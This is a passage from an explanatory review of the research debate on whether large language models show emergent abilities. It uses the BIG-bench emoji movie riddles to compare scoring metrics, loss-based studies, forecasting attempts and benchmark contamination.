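In this formula $\theta$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, and $d_j$ sets how sharply that question separates weak models from strong ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Truong and colleagues analysed 6,612 saved versions of language models and found that ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The shape of the overall curve then depends heavily on how much the questions vary in difficulty.

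In an extreme case, each of 100 multiple-choice riddles would flip from a blind guess to certain success at its own amount of compute. If the flips are spread evenly over a ten-thousandfold range, five models spaced a factor of ten apart across that range will average 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 correct answers, which is a straight line even though each riddle flips suddenly. If the flips in the free-response version, which marks each riddle just as abruptly, all fall within the last tenfold increase, the same five models will score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100.

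The spread may be wider with multiple choice, because a riddle's difficulty then depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that wrong options had a large effect on a set of science questions. The log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions, but for only about 40% when they measured its probability relative to the listed options. Individual questions became more erratic, but if they flip at different model sizes, the overall score can still rise gradually. Item-by-item results for one model family, in both formats, would show whether this happened with the film riddles.

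## Replies and later evidence, 2023 to 2026

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had shown that a smoother score can make a jump in performance disappear. Many researchers who replied asked whether the smoother score still measured the same ability. The emoji movie task is a good test of this because a wrong title can be close to the right one in wording, in subject or in neither.

### What each score records for a wrong title

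The table scores five possible answers to the *Finding Nemo* riddle, counting each word as one token.

| Answer | Exact string match | Token edit distance | Judge that accepts variant titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| finding nemo | 1 | 0 | right |
| finding nemo (2003) | 0 | 1 | right |
| finding dory | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| the emoji movie | 0 | 3 | wrong |
| the looping sentence about a man (16 words) | 0 | 16 | wrong |

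A model that answers *Finding Dory*, the sequel to *Finding Nemo*, has probably interpreted the fish emojis correctly but picked the wrong film. Edit distance gives that answer the same score as the correct title followed by its year. A model that answers *The Emoji Movie* may instead have repeated the words "emoji" and "movie" from the question without using the emojis.

A human or model judge could accept a movie title given with its year. That would remove some unfair zeros, but the judge would still mark every answer right or wrong, so the curve could be just as abrupt.

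The probability a model assigns to the correct title doesn't depend on which answer it happened to write. Suppose the correct title is "finding nemo". One model assigns it a probability of 0.4 and "finding dory" 0.5, while another assigns it 0.001 and "the emoji movie" 0.5. Both answer wrongly if they always write the most probable title, but the probability of the correct title shows that the first is much closer to solving the riddle.

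A model can assign a higher probability to the correct title without getting better at interpreting emojis. A small model might give "finding nemo" a probability of 0.0001 after any string of emojis, and a larger one 0.01, because it has learned that the film is popular. The loss on the title would fall from 9.2 to 4.6 although neither model had used the emojis. Testers could check for this by comparing the title's probability after its own emojis with its probability after the emojis for other films.

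The published evidence on edit distance comes from sums and scrambled words. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 is one edit away from correct but 7,000 too low. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) compared edit distance with exact match on BIG-bench's word-unscrambling task. Exact match showed the usual late rise, while edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off. The two measures were poorly related, and edit distance barely separated easy words from hard ones. Wu and Lo also tried scoring similarity of meaning, counting the score only if the output used no letters from outside the answer. This score separated easy words from hard ones, but it was also poorly related to exact match.

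Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer to this, because their case does not rest on edit distance alone. In their other arithmetic test they kept strict marking, used more sums, and found that even small models were sometimes right. The 2025 survey objects that they plotted those results on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gradual. Both points are right, since the extra sums show that the smaller models had some ability, but a user would still notice the difference between a model that is right one time in ten and one that is nearly always right.

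### Two models that know nothing

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by a team from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, makes a similar objection to the Brier score. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 0.25 has a much better score of 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

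On an emoji riddle with five options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen film has an expected Brier score of 1.6, and a model that gives every film the same probability scores 0.8. Lower scores are better. Only an average score below 0.8 would show that a model had some idea which film the emojis described, assuming that the position of the right answer is not a clue.

The team then re-examined the four BIG-bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had replaced LaMDA's jumps with smooth Brier curves. It concluded that only the largest LaMDA model had beaten the score a model would get by giving every option equal probability. If so, much of the smooth improvement came from models that still could not do the tasks. This conclusion depends on the team's assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, which it made because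 one of the published values seemed too low otherwise.

The team's own experiments are stronger evidence. It trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them roughly every 43 billion tokens on twelve sets of questions. It plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of English and Chinese exam questions and school maths problems, all three models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

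For the two sets of exam questions, the team also tracked the average probability of the correct option and found the same threshold. All-or-nothing marking does not easily explain this. An unfamiliar question format does not obviously explain it either, because a reading test with a similar format showed no threshold. Once performance rose above chance, however, it climbed gradually as the loss fell further. The experiment supports the idea that an ability can be missing until a certain point in training, but gives much less support to the idea that it then arrives all at once.

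A difference in loss could also explain why PaLM 62B beat GPT-3 175B on the emoji movie task. A smaller model can reach a lower loss if it trains on more text, and PaLM 62B trained on more than twice as much. Comparing the two models' losses directly can't confirm this, because loss also depends on the training text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Loss can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. The 2025 survey reports that Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models that predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

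### When easy and hard questions move in opposite directions

Wu and Lo offer another explanation for a curve that stays flat before rising. During the flat stretch, models may be getting better at some questions and worse at others, so the average hardly moves. They tested 56 models on exam questions and five BIG-bench tasks. They score each question as $-(q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options. Unlike the Brier score, this score does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

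They sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the English-language exam benchmark that the Tsinghua team also used, into ten groups by difficulty. On the easiest questions, scores rose with training compute, fell, and then rose again. On the hardest, they fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easiest questions began to rise again, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

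One hard question is where heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave that option an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain the word "doesn't". A model has to process part of the question correctly to make this mistake. The answer *The Emoji Movie* may be a similar mistake. A very small model produces loops, a better one responds to the topic of emojis and a movie, and only a still better one uses the emojis as clues. Three answers are far too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, the probability of the right title could fall for a while as models improve.

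Some of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They ranked them by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted those same models' scores. If the models were guessing with growing confidence, their lucky guesses would fall into the easy group and seem to improve, while their unlucky ones would fall into the hard group and seem to get worse. Larger models that knew more of the answers would then reverse both trends. The result also depends on the metric. With plain accuracy, the hard groups showed no clear recovery, and on two of the BIG-bench tasks the declines disappeared when Wu and Lo stopped rescaling the probabilities to the listed options.

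Their overall curves give some support to each side. The smoother score removed the jump on questions in Persian, one of Wei and colleagues' main examples of emergence, but a sharp rise remained on arithmetic and MMLU. The objection to the Brier score still partly applies to the new score. On four-option questions, the two models with no information about the answers would get −0.75 and about −0.56, so a score can still improve somewhat without any such information.

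### Predicting the rise before it happens

If a jump is only an effect of scoring, researchers should be able to predict it from a smoother measure. Wu and Lo tried this by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold where accuracy starts to rise. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. But they had used the full results to identify the threshold, and had chosen the shapes of the curves to match patterns they had already found. Some other reasonable shapes gave poor forecasts. A fairer test would be to publish a forecast before anyone trains the larger models.

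Ye and colleagues had more data but an easier problem, because the BIG-bench records used to train their network often included results closely related to the ones it had to predict. The share of variation the network explained fell from 95% to 89% when they hid a model family's results on a task at every size, and to 86% when they hid every result for a group of families on a group of tasks. One common mistake was predicting a sudden rise that did not happen.

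Their paper names emoji_movie as an example of a task, but the 94% of variation that the network explained is for emergent tasks overall. To predict PaLM's emoji_movie scores, the network would have had to rely on other model families' results on that task and PaLM's results on other tasks. The other families scored near chance on emoji_movie, so their results would have been little help in predicting PaLM's.

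The network had predicted the largest PaLM model's results poorly from those of smaller models. When Ye and colleagues added a random tenth of that model's own results to the training data, the share of variation explained rose from 15% to 68%. Testing a new model on a few tasks is therefore a good way to estimate its other scores, but this works only after the model has been trained.

### Repeated training runs and rare facts

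Scaling curves usually show one trained model at each size. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that chance differences between training runs can therefore look like a threshold. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting parameters. Near the size where a jump appeared, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. With only one model per size, the same trend could look gradual or sudden, depending on which models happened to learn the task.

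They found a similar split in 80 runs of language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They had reset only the last layers of these models before training them further, so the result may not apply to a model of PaLM's size trained from scratch. The split remained under a continuous score based on loss, which is evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. The split is another reason for caution about PaLM's emoji results, because a single model at 62 billion parameters cannot show how often a model of that size would learn the task.

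The survey also describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. This is only weak evidence for gradual improvement, because if each model family jumps at a different size, the average over many families will still rise gradually.

The survey also reports work by Gu and colleagues (2025), which is closer to the film task because it concerns factual knowledge. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how much of the biographies the models learned. Learning began abruptly as the models got larger, and also as the biographies made up more of the text. Both transitions appeared in the loss, so strict marking did not cause them. Text linking emojis to films is probably a very small part of any training collection, and a model might learn little from it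 until it is large enough or sees enough examples. Nobody in this debate appears to have tested that idea on emojis, but it would explain why both size and training data seemed to matter in 2022.

### Emoji films and newer models

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) includes a small emoji movie test among nearly 100 tests based on Carlini's own conversations with chatbots. The model receives ten well-known film titles, such as *The Matrix* and *Casablanca*, and describes each in up to five emojis. A second prompt gives it the emojis and asks for the titles. The model passes if at least eight of the ten match, ignoring capitalization. "Indiana Jones" does not count for *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, although a lenient judge might accept it.

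*Evaluation Examples*, a page of results for the benchmark, includes models from as late as March 2025.

| Model | Emoji tests passed |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 of 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 of 5 |

These results cannot be used to extend the 2022 curve. The test has only ten films, and the model writes its own clues, so it may use emojis that it can easily interpret. The pass mark can also magnify gains in accuracy. If a model named each film independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise its chance of passing from 17% to 93%. With so few attempts, even the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku could be due to chance.

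A high score on the original 100 riddles would now be hard to interpret. BIG-bench's organisers published the items with their answers, so copies may have entered the training text of later models. The opening of Quanta Magazine's article, which gives the answer to the most famous riddle, also appears on at least one other website. A model that has seen 👦👓⚡️ beside "harry potter" many times can answer from memory, without working out how the glasses and lightning relate to the film. Exact string match gives 1 in either case. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the title would not distinguish the two cases, because memorising the pair raises that probability too.

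Memorised answers could also change the shape of a scaling curve. Larger models generally memorise more of their training text, so the score might rise with size even if skill at new riddles did not. To separate memorisation from skill, testers could write new riddles of similar difficulty for equally well-known films, keep them off the internet, and compare scores on the old and new sets. They would need to test several sizes of one model family. PaLM 540B already got about 91 of the 100 multiple-choice riddles right after one example, so testing only another high-scoring model would reveal little about how the ability first appeared.
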